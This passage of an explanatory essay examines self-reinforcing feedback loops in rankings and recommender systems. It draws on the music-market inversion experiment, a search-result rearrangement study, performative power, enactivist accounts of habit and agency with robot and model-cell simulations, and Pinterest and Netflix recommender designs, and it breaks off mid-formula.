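The best test of whether real people will sustain a false pattern is an experiment that used no machine learning. Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts built an online music market where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) reports the results for 12,207 participants. Some saw no information about other people's choices, so their downloads measure each song's quality, in the limited sense of how often people choose it on their own. Others saw a chart that ranked the songs by earlier participants' downloads.

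After a start-up period, Salganik and Watts inverted the chart in two separate copies of the market. They swapped the download counts of the most and least popular songs, then those of the 2nd and 47th, and so on through all 24 pairs. New participants then used the false chart, and their downloads were added to its counts.

Salganik and Watts found that both the inverted chart and the songs' quality affected downloads. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, because people downloaded the promoted songs more and the demoted ones less. But the very best songs recovered, so the inversion did not last across the whole market.

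Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed the data and drew a more optimistic conclusion. The inversion had promoted the worse song in 20 of the 24 pairs. In all 20, that song's share of later downloads was smaller than its share on the false chart, so its lead shrank. In most pairs, the better song had more downloads than the worse one after the inversion, even though the chart favoured the worse one.

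The song that fell from first to last had the hardest recovery, because people had to scroll to the end of the list to find it. Among the second half of participants, it still got more downloads than the song that had taken its place, 75 to 74 in one market and 99 to 58 in the other. The first result is practically a tie, and the experiment ended while the songs were still recovering.

The two analyses disagree less than they seem to. Salganik and Watts asked whether a false chart changes what people download, while Van de Rijt asked whether the change is large enough to last. A false chart clearly does change downloads, but an inferior option keeps its lead only if later people choose it at least as often as the chart suggests earlier people did.

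Van de Rijt gives an example in which only 15% of people would choose option A over B on their own, but 95% of the first few choose A by chance. If the next group's choices fall halfway between its own taste and the chart, 55% will choose A. The chart then shows about 75%, so 45% of the following group choose A, and A's lead keeps shrinking. As with the biased coin at a feedback strength of one half, each group reproduces only half of the chart's excess over 15%, so A's share falls toward 15%.

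Other experiments showed the same pattern. In a laboratory game, participants guessed which of two urns a ball came from after seeing earlier guesses. When about 90% of the earlier guesses were wrong, 77% of the next guesses were also wrong, compared with 57% when 64% of the earlier guesses were wrong. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, projects that received four donations from researchers later attracted about eight times as many donations as projects that received none, but were no more likely to reach their funding goals.

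These experiments were too short to show where the process ends, so van de Rijt ran a longer one. Online participants made seven choices, each between two options such as pieces of music, wallpapers or election candidates. He first made the less preferred option look popular, but in every trial the preferred option eventually took the lead and kept it.

These results apply where unpopular options remain easy to choose, and van de Rijt excludes cases such as limited shelf space. Recommenders often have a similar limit because they show only a few options. In the music market, even the lowest-placed song was on the page, so anyone who scrolled down could help correct the chart. In the restaurant simulation, diners couldn't choose a venue outside the top 20 on that trip, so they couldn't help correct its ranking, and a venue that had no visitors for four months was permanently removed.

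An earlier version of the music market suggests that even a milder obstacle slows correction. In 2006 Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran two experiments, each with eight separate markets and true download counts. Van de Rijt calculated the correlation between popularity and quality among the later downloads. In the first experiment, which showed the songs in random order on a grid, it averaged 0.78, close to the 0.79 expected if people had ignored each other. In the second, which listed songs by popularity, it averaged 0.66, against an expected 0.75. The match improved over time in all eight markets of the first experiment and in seven of the eight in the second. In the remaining market, a song that was not especially popular elsewhere stayed ahead of the song that came first in all the others.

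### What happens when a search result moves

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measures more directly how much position matters in search results. Its 85 participants installed a browser extension that sometimes rearranged their results. For each search, the extension chose an arrangement at random and applied it before the page became visible. The participants searched as usual for five months, from September 2023 to January 2024, and the study analysed 45,625 clicks, nearly all of them on Google.

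Normally the first result received 43% of clicks. When the extension swapped it with the second, the same result received 24%, a relative loss of about 44%. When the extension swapped the first and third results, the original first result lost more than half of its clicks. Because the arrangements were random, differences in the quality of the results can't explain these losses.

Adverts and shopping boxes strengthened the effect. On searches where Google normally shows a shopping box, moving the top result down one place and adding the usual adverts and boxes reduced its clicks by 66% compared with a page with neither change. Only 3.2% of the recorded searches were of this kind, so the 66% figure is less certain than the others.

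Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all of the rankings they tried were close to performatively stable, at least if the search engine uses one order for everyone. An engine that ranked results by clicks alone would keep Google's second or third result in first place if it started with that result there. So there may be several stable rankings, and an engine's history could determine which one it has.

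Position did not explain all the clicks, however, because Google's top result received more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when put there. An engine could detect this difference by comparing results in the same position, much as the corrected urn accounts for the number of patrols. Engineers have developed many methods for removing position bias from click data, so a real search engine may be less easily trapped than one that counts raw clicks.

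The participants were people the researchers knew or had contacted personally, so they may not be typical. But in its case against Google, the European Commission reported a similar loss for a drop of two places. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service.

### Performative power

The search experiment was designed to measure performative power, a concept from Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*. It is the largest average change in people's data that a company could cause by changing its algorithm:

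P = max over f of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here u is a person, z(u) is that person's data under the current algorithm, and z_f(u) is what the data would be if the company switched to algorithm f. The function "dist" measures how far apart the two are, and E averages that distance over chance variation. For a video platform, z(u) could be the minutes a person spends watching a certain kind of video. If the most influential change available to the platform would shift this viewing time by 12 minutes for half of its viewers and not at all for the rest, the platform's performative power would be 6 minutes.

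P is a maximum over all possible algorithms, so the effect of any one change gives a lower bound. Swapping the first and third search results reduced clicks on the first result by 27 percentage points, so Google's power over whether these participants clicked on it was at least 0.27. This approach also doesn't require defining a market, which is often difficult in competition cases against platforms that serve several groups of customers at once.

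Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use performative power to explain two ways in which a company can improve its predictions. It can learn, by fitting a model more closely to people's current behaviour, or it can steer, by changing their behaviour into something easier to predict. If φ is the current model and θ a possible replacement, the performative risk of θ splits into

Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

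The first part is how well θ predicts today's data, and the part in brackets is how much the loss changes because deploying θ changes the data. In the coin example, the optimal model would have a loss of 0.1944 on the stable model's data, compared with 0.1875 for the stable model itself. But deploying the optimal model changes the coin, which lowers its loss by 0.0111 to 0.1833. Its advantage over the stable model comes entirely from this steering, which retraining ignores.

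A company with little performative power gains almost nothing from steering its users, so it may as well train on current data. In Hardt and colleagues' theoretical market, a monopoly had the most performative power, and competition between two companies with interchangeable services could reduce that power to zero.

Performative power measures how much people's behaviour changes, in any direction. A traffic service that empties a road by predicting a jam there has performative power, even though the prediction turns out false as a result. A search engine has it even if it never trains on clicks. A ranking sustains itself only if its effects also favour the same ranking and the company uses the resulting data in a way that preserves those effects.

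### Which parts of the loop have researchers observed?

None of the studies described here follows a company's working model through repeated real retraining. The closest are the simulations by Weng and colleagues and by Barlacchi and colleagues, which retrain actual recommendation algorithms many times, but on the choices of simulated people. The policing urn is simpler and uses a count of balls instead of a trained model.

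The search experiment used real people and a real search engine, but it measured only how what was displayed affected what people clicked. The music market also used real people, and it had a full feedback loop, since each person's downloads changed the chart that the next person saw. But the chart was only a running total, and no one chose a loss or fitted a model to the data.

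## What makes a behaviour a self-sustaining habit?

In the online music market, a song's high chart position brought it downloads that helped keep it there. Enactivists describe habits as circular in much the same way. Their definition also requires the mechanisms that produce a behaviour to depend on that behaviour.

Psychologists have more often thought of a habit as an automatic response to a cue, such as checking a phone when it buzzes. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese (2019), in *The Enactive Approach to Habits*, trace this view to a long tradition that explains habits by associations between ideas, or between a stimulus and a response. One example is Edward Thorndike's Law of Exercise, according to which the more often an animal has responded to a situation in a certain way, the stronger the connection between the situation and the response becomes. Enactivists agree that repetition matters,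 but they follow thinkers such as John Dewey, Maurice Merleau-Ponty and Jean Piaget, and think of a habit as involving the whole organism, its other habits and its surroundings.

Many enactivists use a definition of habit from Xabier Barandiaran's 2008 doctoral thesis. Egbert and Barandiaran (2014) adopt it as their working definition in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*. A habit is a "self-sustaining pattern of sensorimotor coordination", which forms when the stability of a way of acting becomes coupled to the stability of the mechanisms that generate it. Sensorimotor coordination is the regular relation between what a body does and what it senses. For example, a cyclist feels the bicycle tilt and steers, which changes the tilt and so the next movement of the handlebars. Riding also strengthens the nerve pathways that make this steering possible.

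Egbert and Barandiaran compare habits to trails across a field. Walkers trample the grass, and the barer ground attracts more walkers. If people stop using a trail, the grass grows back, so only regularly used trails survive.

### Closure and precariousness

Enactivists use two concepts to make "self-sustaining" more exact. A network of processes has operational closure if each process depends on at least one other in the network and supports at least one other. It is precarious if the processes would run down without the network. In the blog post *The Enactive Approach*, Evan Thompson calls a system autonomous if it meets both conditions, a definition developed with Ezequiel Di Paolo.

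Closure is possible without precariousness. Two pendulum clocks on the same shelf can affect each other's timing and stay synchronised, but either would keep ticking without the other. The marble in its bowl meets neither condition, while the candle flame comes closer to meeting both, since its heat and its supply of wax vapour would each stop without the other.

A closed network can still depend on its surroundings. A bacterium's network of reactions, for example, would stop without sugar from outside. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) gives a rule for deciding where such a system ends. A process belongs to the environment if the network depends on it but it does not depend on the network. The bacterium may use up some of the sugar in a pond, but whatever produces the sugar would continue without the bacterium.

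These ideas grew out of the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, which Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed in the 1970s to explain what makes a cell alive. The cell's material changes constantly while the organisation of its reactions stays the same. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) stress that later enactivists have extended this theory and in some respects departed from it. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese review one such extension, which applies closure and precariousness to habits. In a habit, the network includes processes in the nervous system, the rest of the body and the environment.

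Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, distinguish three ways a system can be fragile: systemic, processual and thermodynamic. They illustrate all three with a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid of the Game of Life, a simulation in which squares switch on and off according to fixed rules. The kinds of fragility differ in which aspects of a system its definition fixes and which have to emerge. Aspects that have to emerge can disintegrate without continual upkeep. This matters for any claim that a model maintains itself, because whatever the modeller has fixed in advance cannot fall apart.

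### A robot that forms habits

Egbert and Barandiaran simulated a robot whose controller works like the grass in the field. The robot's sensorimotor state lists the current values of all its sensors and motors, each rescaled to between 0 and 1. For example, a robot with two light sensors and two wheels has a state of four numbers.

As the robot moves, the controller records its movements as nodes. Each node stores a sensorimotor state p, the direction and speed at which the state was changing, and a weight w. When the robot later enters a similar state, nearby nodes make the motors change as they did before and also pull them towards the motor values stored in the nodes. The controller averages these influences, and closer and heavier nodes count for more. The controller can't set the sensor readings directly, because they depend on where the wheels take the robot.

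If x is the robot's current state, the weight of a node changes according to

dw/dt = −1 + 10 × d(p, x).

The function d measures closeness and is 1 when the robot is exactly in the node's state, falling quickly towards 0 as the robot moves away. A node loses one unit of weight per unit of time and regains up to ten while the robot is in its state. It keeps its weight in the long run only if the robot spends about a tenth of the time in that state, or longer nearby.

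Suppose the robot repeats a loop that takes 10 units of time. If it spends 2 units at a node's state, the node gains 20 in weight and loses 10, so its weight increases with every loop. If it spends only half a unit there, the node gains 5 and loses 10, so its weight decreases. "Nearby" is a narrow range, since a robot that stayed more than about 0.054 away from a node's state would not reinforce the node enough to offset the decay.

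This version of the model never deletes a fading node, but the node loses influence to newer ones. A new node has a weight of 0. If the robot neglects a node for 1,000 units of time, its weight falls to −1,000, and it contributes only about 13% of the average when combined with an equally close new node.

In the first experiment, a simple program drove a robot back and forth on one side of a light for 20 time units while the controller recorded nodes. The controller then took over, and the robot kept moving at about the same speed and distance from the light. When the researchers moved it back to its starting point, it soon returned to the same movement. The controller cannot learn some behaviours this way. For example, it could not learn to make large movements for ten seconds and then small ones, because nothing in the robot's sensorimotor state indicates when to switch.

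The second experiment used a robot with two wheels and two light sensors. For 100 units of time, a training program made it approach the light directly, approach it with a wiggle, or avoid it. Every 50 units, the researchers moved the robot to a random place and gave its motors random values. After training, the robot kept doing whichever of the three behaviours it had been trained to do.

These behaviours lasted longer than the nodes would have stayed effective without reinforcement. The nodes steered the robot back through the states in which they had been recorded, and these visits restored their weights. Egbert and Barandiaran regard this as their first clear example of a habit. They stress that the habit includes not only the nodes but also the behaviour and the features of the environment that make it possible. If someone blocked the robot's path for long enough, the nodes would fade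 and the habit would disappear.

The third experiment had no training. The researchers gave the controller 5,000 nodes along 100 random paths through the space of possible states, then started the robot repeatedly from random positions. Within each trial of 100 units of time, the robot fell into a repetitive movement. The researchers sorted these movements by eye into five groups. In one group, the robot circled the light in a square with rounded corners. All five kept the robot within a certain range of distances from the light, though other random starts produced habits that kept it away from the light.

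The researchers wrote the rule of decay and reinforcement themselves, so the simulation can't establish that animals' habits work this way. The simulated robot's wheels, sensors and rules are also fixed and can't break down. But the researchers didn't choose which movements would survive in the third experiment. That depended on the random nodes together with the robot's body and the light.

A habit in this model can reinforce itself without being an attractor, a pattern to which the robot returns after a disturbance. Egbert and Barandiaran saw one robot turn in tight circles that each brought it slightly closer to the light. The circling reinforced the nodes that produced it, but it also carried the robot away from the conditions the circling depended on. The robot eventually reached states where other nodes took over, and the circling stopped.

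### One habit or many?

A follow-up, *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* (2022), makes the decay stricter. A node now affects the robot only while its weight is above zero, so a neglected node effectively disappears. In unfamiliar states the robot moves at random, which lets it find new patterns. The environment also contains a moving source of light and sound, and each robot can sense either the light or the sound.

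The researchers ran ten robots of each kind and examined one of each in detail, choosing robots that had shown many habits and returned to earlier ones. Other robots quickly settled into a single pattern for the rest of the run. The chosen visual robot had seven distinct habits. One appeared at about time 250 and did not return until about time 1,250, when a few repetitions strengthened its nodes enough for them to last almost to the end of the run. A habit can therefore lapse for a long time and still persist if the robot resumes it before its nodes disappear.

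The type of sensor also affected which habits could last. Among 50 robots with visual sensors and 50 with auditory sensors, patterns of motor activity were more alike within each group than between the groups. Both groups had the same motors and controller, so the difference came from how movement changed what the robot sensed.

Neglected nodes now lose all their influence, so neither the nodes nor the behaviour would last without the other. According to the 2022 paper, such habits count as autonomous "under some readings of the enactivist literature".

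The qualification reflects a question that Egbert and Barandiaran left open in 2014, which is whether a single habit is enough for genuine autonomy or whether it takes a whole "ecology" of habits that regulate one another. Habits can cooperate or compete. For example, a robot that habitually avoids the light will never enter the states in which a habit of circling close to it could form. According to Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese, Barandiaran's thesis argued that one isolated habit would take over the mechanisms of behaviour and run rigidly, while a network of habits could adjust to new situations and give up a particular habit when that benefits the whole.

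The difference matters for bad habits. If we judge a habit only by whether it continues, then smoking is good whenever it leads to more smoking. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese avoid this conclusion by looking at the person's whole network of habits. They call a habit bad if it consistently prevents other habits and actions that the situation calls for, and so harms the person's well-being. For example, playing video games becomes a bad habit when it regularly displaces homework, chores and time with friends.

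### When is a system an agent?

An agent in the enactive sense does more than keep a pattern going. Barandiaran and colleagues propose three conditions for agency, each necessary and together sufficient.

The first condition is individuality, meaning that the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them, whereas a cell produces the membrane and the reactions that make it a unit. Barandiaran and colleagues think people usually call robots agents for weaker reasons: their parts are fastened together and they do something a designer finds useful.

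The second is interactional asymmetry, which requires the system to be an active source of its interaction with the environment. This is hard to define. Energy use is a poor test, because a gliding bird is acting even though the wind supplies most of the energy. Statistical measures of influence are also problematic, because a person diving into the sea and a person falling off the same cliff move almost identically for most of the way down.

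Barandiaran and colleagues' solution is to ask whether the system changes the conditions of the interaction. In simplified notation, with S for the state of the system and E for that of its environment,

dS/dt = F(S, E), dE/dt = G(S, E), Δp = H(S).

The first two equations are symmetrical, since the system and the environment each affect the other. The third describes how the system changes, over some limited period, the conditions p under which they interact. For example, the diver uses leg muscles to go from standing on rock to falling through air. Gravity then pulls the diver down, but the diver caused the change in conditions.

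The third condition is normativity, which requires the system to regulate its interactions according to norms that come from its own organisation, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standard. A bacterium can fail in this sense by not reaching food, but a planet following its orbit cannot. Barandiaran and colleagues use five cases to show how the conditions differ.

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the active source? | Does the interaction serve its own norms? | Is it an agent? |
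|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell absorbing substances by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
| Person having a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium whose metabolism guides its swimming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The answers apply to particular interactions. A person with Parkinson's disease is an agent in many ways, but the tremor is not one of their actions.

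The full definition combines these conditions with closure and precariousness. An agent is an autonomous system that regulates its interactions with the environment in a way that helps maintain some of the processes that constitute it. The system need not be alive. Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly allow the processes to be patterns of brain activity, loops of sensing and movement, or social habits. They also argue that the regulation has to come from the system as a whole. If a component enforces a fixed norm regardless of the system's current state and organisation, they count it as an external constraint.

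### The limits of a model cell

The norms in this definition come from the system's viability conditions, the range of internal states and surroundings in which it can continue to maintain itself. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, built a model cell to define these conditions precisely. Earlier researchers had often chosen the limits themselves, for instance by declaring an animal dead when its food or water fell below a set level, but Barandiaran and Egbert wanted the limits to follow from the cell's own chemistry.

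Their cell contains a chemical A, which stands for all the substances of its metabolism, and a food chemical F. Two units of A can convert one unit of food into a third unit of A. The reaction also runs backwards, and A steadily breaks down into waste. If A and F also stand for the concentrations of the two chemicals, then

dA/dt = −0.075A³ + ½FA² − A.

The first term is the backward reaction, the second is the production of new A from food, and the third is decay. Making new A requires existing A, so a cell with too little A cannot make enough to replace what it loses.

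If the food level stays at 1.4, the concentration of A stops changing at three values: 0, about 1.76 and about 7.57. At A = 1, decay is faster than production and A falls at a rate of 0.375. At A = 3, production is faster and A rises at 1.275. At A = 9, the backward reaction is so strong that A falls again. A cell that starts above 1.76 will therefore approach the living state at 7.57, and one that starts below 1.76 will approach 0 and die. A cell exactly at 1.76 stays there only if undisturbed; even a slight disturbance moves it away, as happened with the price forecast of −1.

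As food decreases, the living state and the tipping point move closer together. They meet at a food level of about 1.09, where A is about 3.65. The living state therefore disappears while the cell still contains a substantial amount of A, instead of shrinking gradually to 0. Below that food level, the only resting point is 0, and even a cell with plenty of A will die unless the food increases.

Barandiaran and Egbert use these results to divide the possible combinations of A and F into regions:

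- In the viable region, the cell will stay alive if its food level remains the same.
- In the precarious region, the cell is still alive but will die unless its food level changes.
- In the terminal region, the cell is still alive, but no possible change in food can save it, because there is a limit to how fast food can enter.
- In the dead region, A is 0 and the cell can produce nothing.

A cell with A = 5 and a food level of 1, for example, is in the precarious region. It has more A than it needs to survive at a food level of 1.4, but it is losing 1.875 units of A per unit of time. If the food level rises to 1.4 before A falls below 1.76, the cell will recover. The longer the rise takes, the more food the cell needs. When A has fallen to 2, the food level must exceed 1.3, and at A = 1 it must exceed 2.15.

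"Precarious" has a narrower meaning here than in the definition of autonomy. A cell in the viable region is still precarious in the general sense, since its reactions would stop if the network broke down. It is outside the precarious region because it isn't heading for that breakdown under current conditions.

With these regions, norms can come in degrees. For each point in the precarious region, Barandiaran and Egbert calculate the smallest steady increase in food that would bring the cell back to the viable region in time. They call the set of these increases the normative field. The increase is zero in the viable region. In the precarious region, it is small for a cell with plenty of A, which has time to recover, and large for a cell low on both A and food.

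### Establishing a norm and following it

Barandiaran and Egbert borrow the philosopher Georges Canguilhem's distinction between establishing norms and following them. The model cell establishes a norm because its own reactions determine how much food it needs, and different reaction rates would give it different limits. A coffee machine works well or badly only by the standards of its designers and users, so the same machine could be broken for one purpose and good for another.

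To follow its norm, the cell must change its food level through its behaviour. Barandiaran and Egbert let the cell swim in a simulated environment where food is most plentiful at the centre. One version moves like the bacterium *E. coli*, swimming straight ahead while food seems to be increasing and otherwise turning in a random direction. Its estimate of the change in food contains random errors.

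The first of three typical cells starts far from the centre, moves slightly the wrong way and then turns towards the food, but dies before it gets enough. The second starts in the precarious region and survives despite two mistakes. It swims away from the food on its way to safety, and later it briefly leaves the viable region again. The third also survives.

Barandiaran and Egbert define norm-following behaviour as behaviour that changes the cell's situation in the direction that the normative field requires, whether or not it saves the cell. The first cell was following its norm once it turned towards the food, although too slowly to save itself. They call the part of the precarious region from which a cell's behaviour can rescue it the adaptive region, and the part from which it can't the futile region. The boundary depends on how fast the cell swims and how much food there is. If the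 richest spot had a food level of 2, a cell at A = 1 would die there, even though a level of 2.2 could have saved it.

The norm describes what would happen under various conditions and what the cell would have to do to avoid dying. It does not push the cell to do anything. Barandiaran and Egbert therefore call norms "virtual" and say it makes no sense to credit them with causal effects. An observer could work out the normative field from the equation without finding any part of the cell that contains it.

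Barandiaran and Egbert also point out a weakness in their model, which is that the cell's swimming responds to food and not to A. A starving cell and a well-fed one therefore react to the same change in food in the same way, and the behaviour follows the norm only because more food is always good for this cell. They suggest making the swimming depend on A, so that the processes that set the norm would also affect how the cell follows it. Many species of real bacteria adjust their swimming to their metabolism. They also accept that their cell may fail the other two conditions of agency, because a single reaction is too simple to make an individual and the environment fully controls the swimming.

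### Adaptivity

The cell can return to its living state without swimming. If a disturbance reduces A from 7.57 to 3 while the food level stays at 1.4, A will rise again because production exceeds decay. The cell does not have to detect anything or change its behaviour.

Di Paolo introduced the concept of adaptivity in 2005 for a more demanding ability. Barandiaran and Egbert quote the definition, which applies when a system's state is close enough to the boundary of viability to put it at risk. An adaptive system can, in some circumstances, distinguish tendencies that bring it closer to the boundary from those that take it further away. It then weakens or reverses the dangerous tendencies so that its future states don't reach the boundary "with an outward velocity".

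The velocity matters because two systems in the same state can face different risks. Suppose two cells both have A = 4, but one is at a food level of 1.4 and gaining A, while the other is at 0.9 and losing it. A system that monitored only its current amount of A would treat the two cases alike. An adaptive system would respond to the decline in the second case before reaching the limit.

Adaptivity also gives an organism reasons to prefer one viable situation to another. Without it, every situation the organism could survive would be equally acceptable. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese explain that an adaptive organism can avoid risky situations and seek better ones. Enactivists call this "sense-making" because the organism's surroundings matter to it as good or bad.

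Barandiaran and Egbert regard Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity as perhaps the most complete available, but too vague to use for measurement. It does not specify how close to the boundary is close enough, or how to define a tendency. Their normative field partly addresses this by giving the required change at every point in the precarious region. However, their "adaptive region" is a weaker concept than Di Paolo's "adaptivity", because it includes any state from which the cell's behaviour leads to safety, even if the cell never distinguishes a dangerous tendency from a harmless one.

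A habit would be adaptive if it could keep itself going when conditions change. The robot's controller provides some stability, because its nodes pull the motors back towards familiar values after a disturbance. Egbert and Barandiaran suggest that some habits might also reorganise themselves to survive radical changes in their environment, but they did not test this in their 2014 experiments.

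## Is the retraining loop a sensorimotor circuit?

The simulated robot's habits form a loop through its sensors, controller and wheels and the light it moves around. *A Dynamical Systems Account of Sensorimotor Contingencies* (Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran, 2013) describes such loops more generally, using five changing quantities: the state of the environment, the position of the body, the sensor readings, the agent's internal state and its motor commands. What the agent senses changes its internal state, which sets the motor commands. These move the body, and the movement changes what the agent senses next.

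Buhrmann and colleagues write about perception and don't discuss recommenders, but each of their quantities has a plausible counterpart in one. The environment corresponds to the viewers and the available videos, the position of the body to the videos now on the screen, sensor readings to logged responses, the internal state to the model's parameters, and motor commands to rankings. The match is only structural and does not imply that a recommender perceives anything.

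### Four kinds of regularity

Supporters of the sensorimotor approach to perception hold that perceiving depends on mastering the regular ways in which sensation changes with movement. Buhrmann and colleagues argue that this description covers four different things. One of their examples is a person squeezing a sponge to find out how soft it is.

| Regularity | Definition | With the sponge | In a recommender |
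|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor environment | What the agent would sense after every possible movement | How the pressure on the fingertips varies as they close | The responses that every possible ranking would bring |
| Sensorimotor habitat | The paths the agent takes from various starting points once sensing affects movement | Squeezing until the resistance is high, then letting go, over and over | The sequences of models and logs that retraining produces from various first models |
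| Sensorimotor coordination | A reliable pattern that contributes to a task | Using this rhythm to tell soft sponges from hard ones | A recurring ranking that helps the service do its job |
| Sensorimotor strategy | An organisation of such patterns that the agent uses because it is better by some standard | Squeezing several times for accuracy, or once for speed | A mix of ranking patterns that the company prefers after testing |

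The sensorimotor environment corresponds closely to the distribution map. Buhrmann and colleagues define the sensorimotor environment by cutting the link between the agent's internal state and its motors and letting the motor commands vary freely. Perdomo and colleagues similarly interpret the distribution map as the data that would result if someone intervened to set the parameters to θ. Both definitions cover actions that the system may never take.

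The match is not exact, because D(θ) starts from the parameters rather than the ranking, so it combines two steps, from parameters to ranking and from ranking to responses. The browser extension rearranged people's search results at random, so it measured part of the second step separately from the first.

The habitat also depends on how the system learns. In the earlier price example, a forecast of θ produces a price change of 1 + 2θ, and retraining moves away from the only correct forecast, −1. Now suppose the forecaster adds a penalty on large predictions, as Hardt proposes, and sets it so that each new forecast is a third of the last price change. A forecast of −0.9 then leads to forecasts of about −0.27, 0.16 and 0.44, and eventually to 1. The traders respond exactly as before, so the sensorimotor environment is the same, but the habitat has changed completely. (The new resting point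 is also a bad forecast, because a forecast of 1 produces a change of 3.)

Buhrmann and colleagues would call a stable pattern sensorimotor coordination only if it helped the system do its task. A broken guided missile may fly in a regular way, but this would not count unless it helped the missile track aircraft. In the policing urn, an unequal split of patrols between two districts with equal crime can persist without helping the police find out where crime happens, so it would not count either.

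A strategy requires a standard for comparing patterns. *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes Netflix's standard, a reward system that scores viewers' reactions. Watching a series in one night scores higher than watching ten minutes of a film. Engineers used A/B tests, which give different versions of a service to randomly chosen groups of users, to tune the scores to reflect long-term satisfaction. The engineers supply the standard, which Buhrmann and colleagues' definition allows because it doesn't specify where norms must come from.

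### The fast loop and the slow loop

Many recommenders react to a user's latest clicks long before anyone retrains them. The image-sharing service Pinterest gives its ranking model a record of each user's last 100 actions, according to *TransAct* (Xia, Badani and colleagues, 2023). In the fast loop, saving or hiding an image changes this record and can change the next ranking, while the model's parameters stay the same. In the slow loop, Pinterest retrains the model from scratch twice a week.

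Netflix's system has both loops too. It builds the homepage a few rows at a time and adds the viewer's reactions to earlier rows to the model's input before choosing more. Daily updates change the model's parameters.

The fast loop looks more like an animal's sensing and acting, because it follows one person's responses in order and reacts to them immediately. It can also reinforce itself. Xia and colleagues warn of a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed keeps offering content similar to what the user has just engaged with. Adding the action record increased the number of images people saved by 11%, but reduced the variety of broad topics they saw by 2–3%. To limit this loss, the engineers hide a random stretch of up to 24 hours of recent actions from the model during training.

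The fast loop can carry a habit even though the clicks do not change the parameters. The simulated robot also uses its nodes according to a fixed rule, and its habits depend on the nodes it has recorded. The action record can play the same part as those nodes. Suppose a user takes 20 actions a day, most of them on the cooking images that fill the feed. As long as this continues, the record will contain mostly actions on cooking images. If the user turns to other topics, the old actions drop out of the record within five days.

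The comparison is limited because the weights of the robot's nodes decay constantly, whereas a user's record does not change during a two-week holiday. The retraining loop also passes through a person, whose own interest in cooking may account for much of the pattern.

A longer record makes the pattern depend less on repetition. *TransAct V2* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the system that keeps up to roughly 10,000 actions per user, a length based on two years of activity. For each image it might show, the system looks up the most similar actions in the record. At 20 actions a day, an action would stay in the record for about 500 days. During that time, an abandoned interest in cooking could affect the ranking whenever a cooking image was a candidate. The engineers wanted the longer history partly because short ones can trap users in an echo chamber.

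The slow retraining loop can carry a pattern that belongs to the whole recommender, not just to one user's feed. Such a pattern fits the enactive definition of a habit better, because the rankings help rebuild the parameters that produce them. The retraining loop is also the one that performative prediction describes.

Part of Netflix's slow loop is especially similar to the robot. In the first stage of training, the model learns to reproduce homepages that viewers responded to well. Most models in performative prediction learn only from people's responses, but this one also learns to repeat the system's own past actions, much as the robot's nodes store past movements. Wang and colleagues warn that once the model is in use, it would increasingly imitate pages made by its earlier versions, and its quality could degenerate. They therefore add a second stage that trains the model on the reward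 scores.

### Batches, crowds and missing responses

Retraining happens in batches, while the robot senses and moves continuously. Buhrmann and colleagues accept descriptions in discrete steps, so this difference doesn't settle the question. Some recommenders also learn almost continuously. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, that trains on users' actions as they arrive. The system sends what it has learned about particular users and videos to the live service every few minutes, and updates the rest of the network less often.

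The relative speed of learning and response matters more. Buhrmann and colleagues simulated an agent that moves along a line and has to approach narrow shapes and avoid wide ones. It swings back and forth beside a narrow shape because each movement changes its sensor reading before its internal state can settle. If the reading were held constant, the internal state would settle and the swinging would stop. A recommender retrained monthly can't produce this kind of pattern through retraining within a month, because its parameters stay fixed however viewers respond. A system like ByteDance's might produce it, because its parameters are updated much more often.

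The second difference is that one model serves many people at once. The robot has a single history in which each state leads to the next, whereas a training batch combines thousands of separate histories. The people whose clicks shaped a new model may not be the ones who see its rankings. The slow loop therefore runs through a sequence of models and data distributions, but no single viewer has to take part in the whole sequence.

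Combining people also affects how strongly a pattern reinforces itself. Hardt allows the feedback strength to differ between kinds of users or videos. Suppose everyone would watch a video for 10 seconds if the prediction had no influence. For half the viewers, each predicted second adds half a second of viewing, and for the others it adds nothing. If the model can distinguish the two groups, its predictions will settle at 20 seconds for the first and 10 for the second. Otherwise, they will settle at about 13.3 seconds for everyone, because each predicted second adds only a quarter of a second of viewing on average.

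A recommender also learns only from people's responses to what it shows them, much as a person can feel how soft a sponge is only by touching it. In both cases, the system's actions determine which part of its sensorimotor environment it samples. The difference is that a recommender's engineers can deliberately sample the rest. Pinterest, for example, shuffles the images in a very small share of sessions and evaluates its models on those sessions, so that an image's usual position does not distort the results.

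### Environments with memory

The basic distribution map has no memory, so it leaves out lasting changes in people. Someone who has watched recommended cooking clips for a year may have learned to cook and may now respond differently to the same recommendations. In Buhrmann and colleagues' equations, by contrast, the environment has a state that carries over from one moment to the next.

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, add such a state to performative prediction. They replace the distribution map with a transition map,

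dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ),

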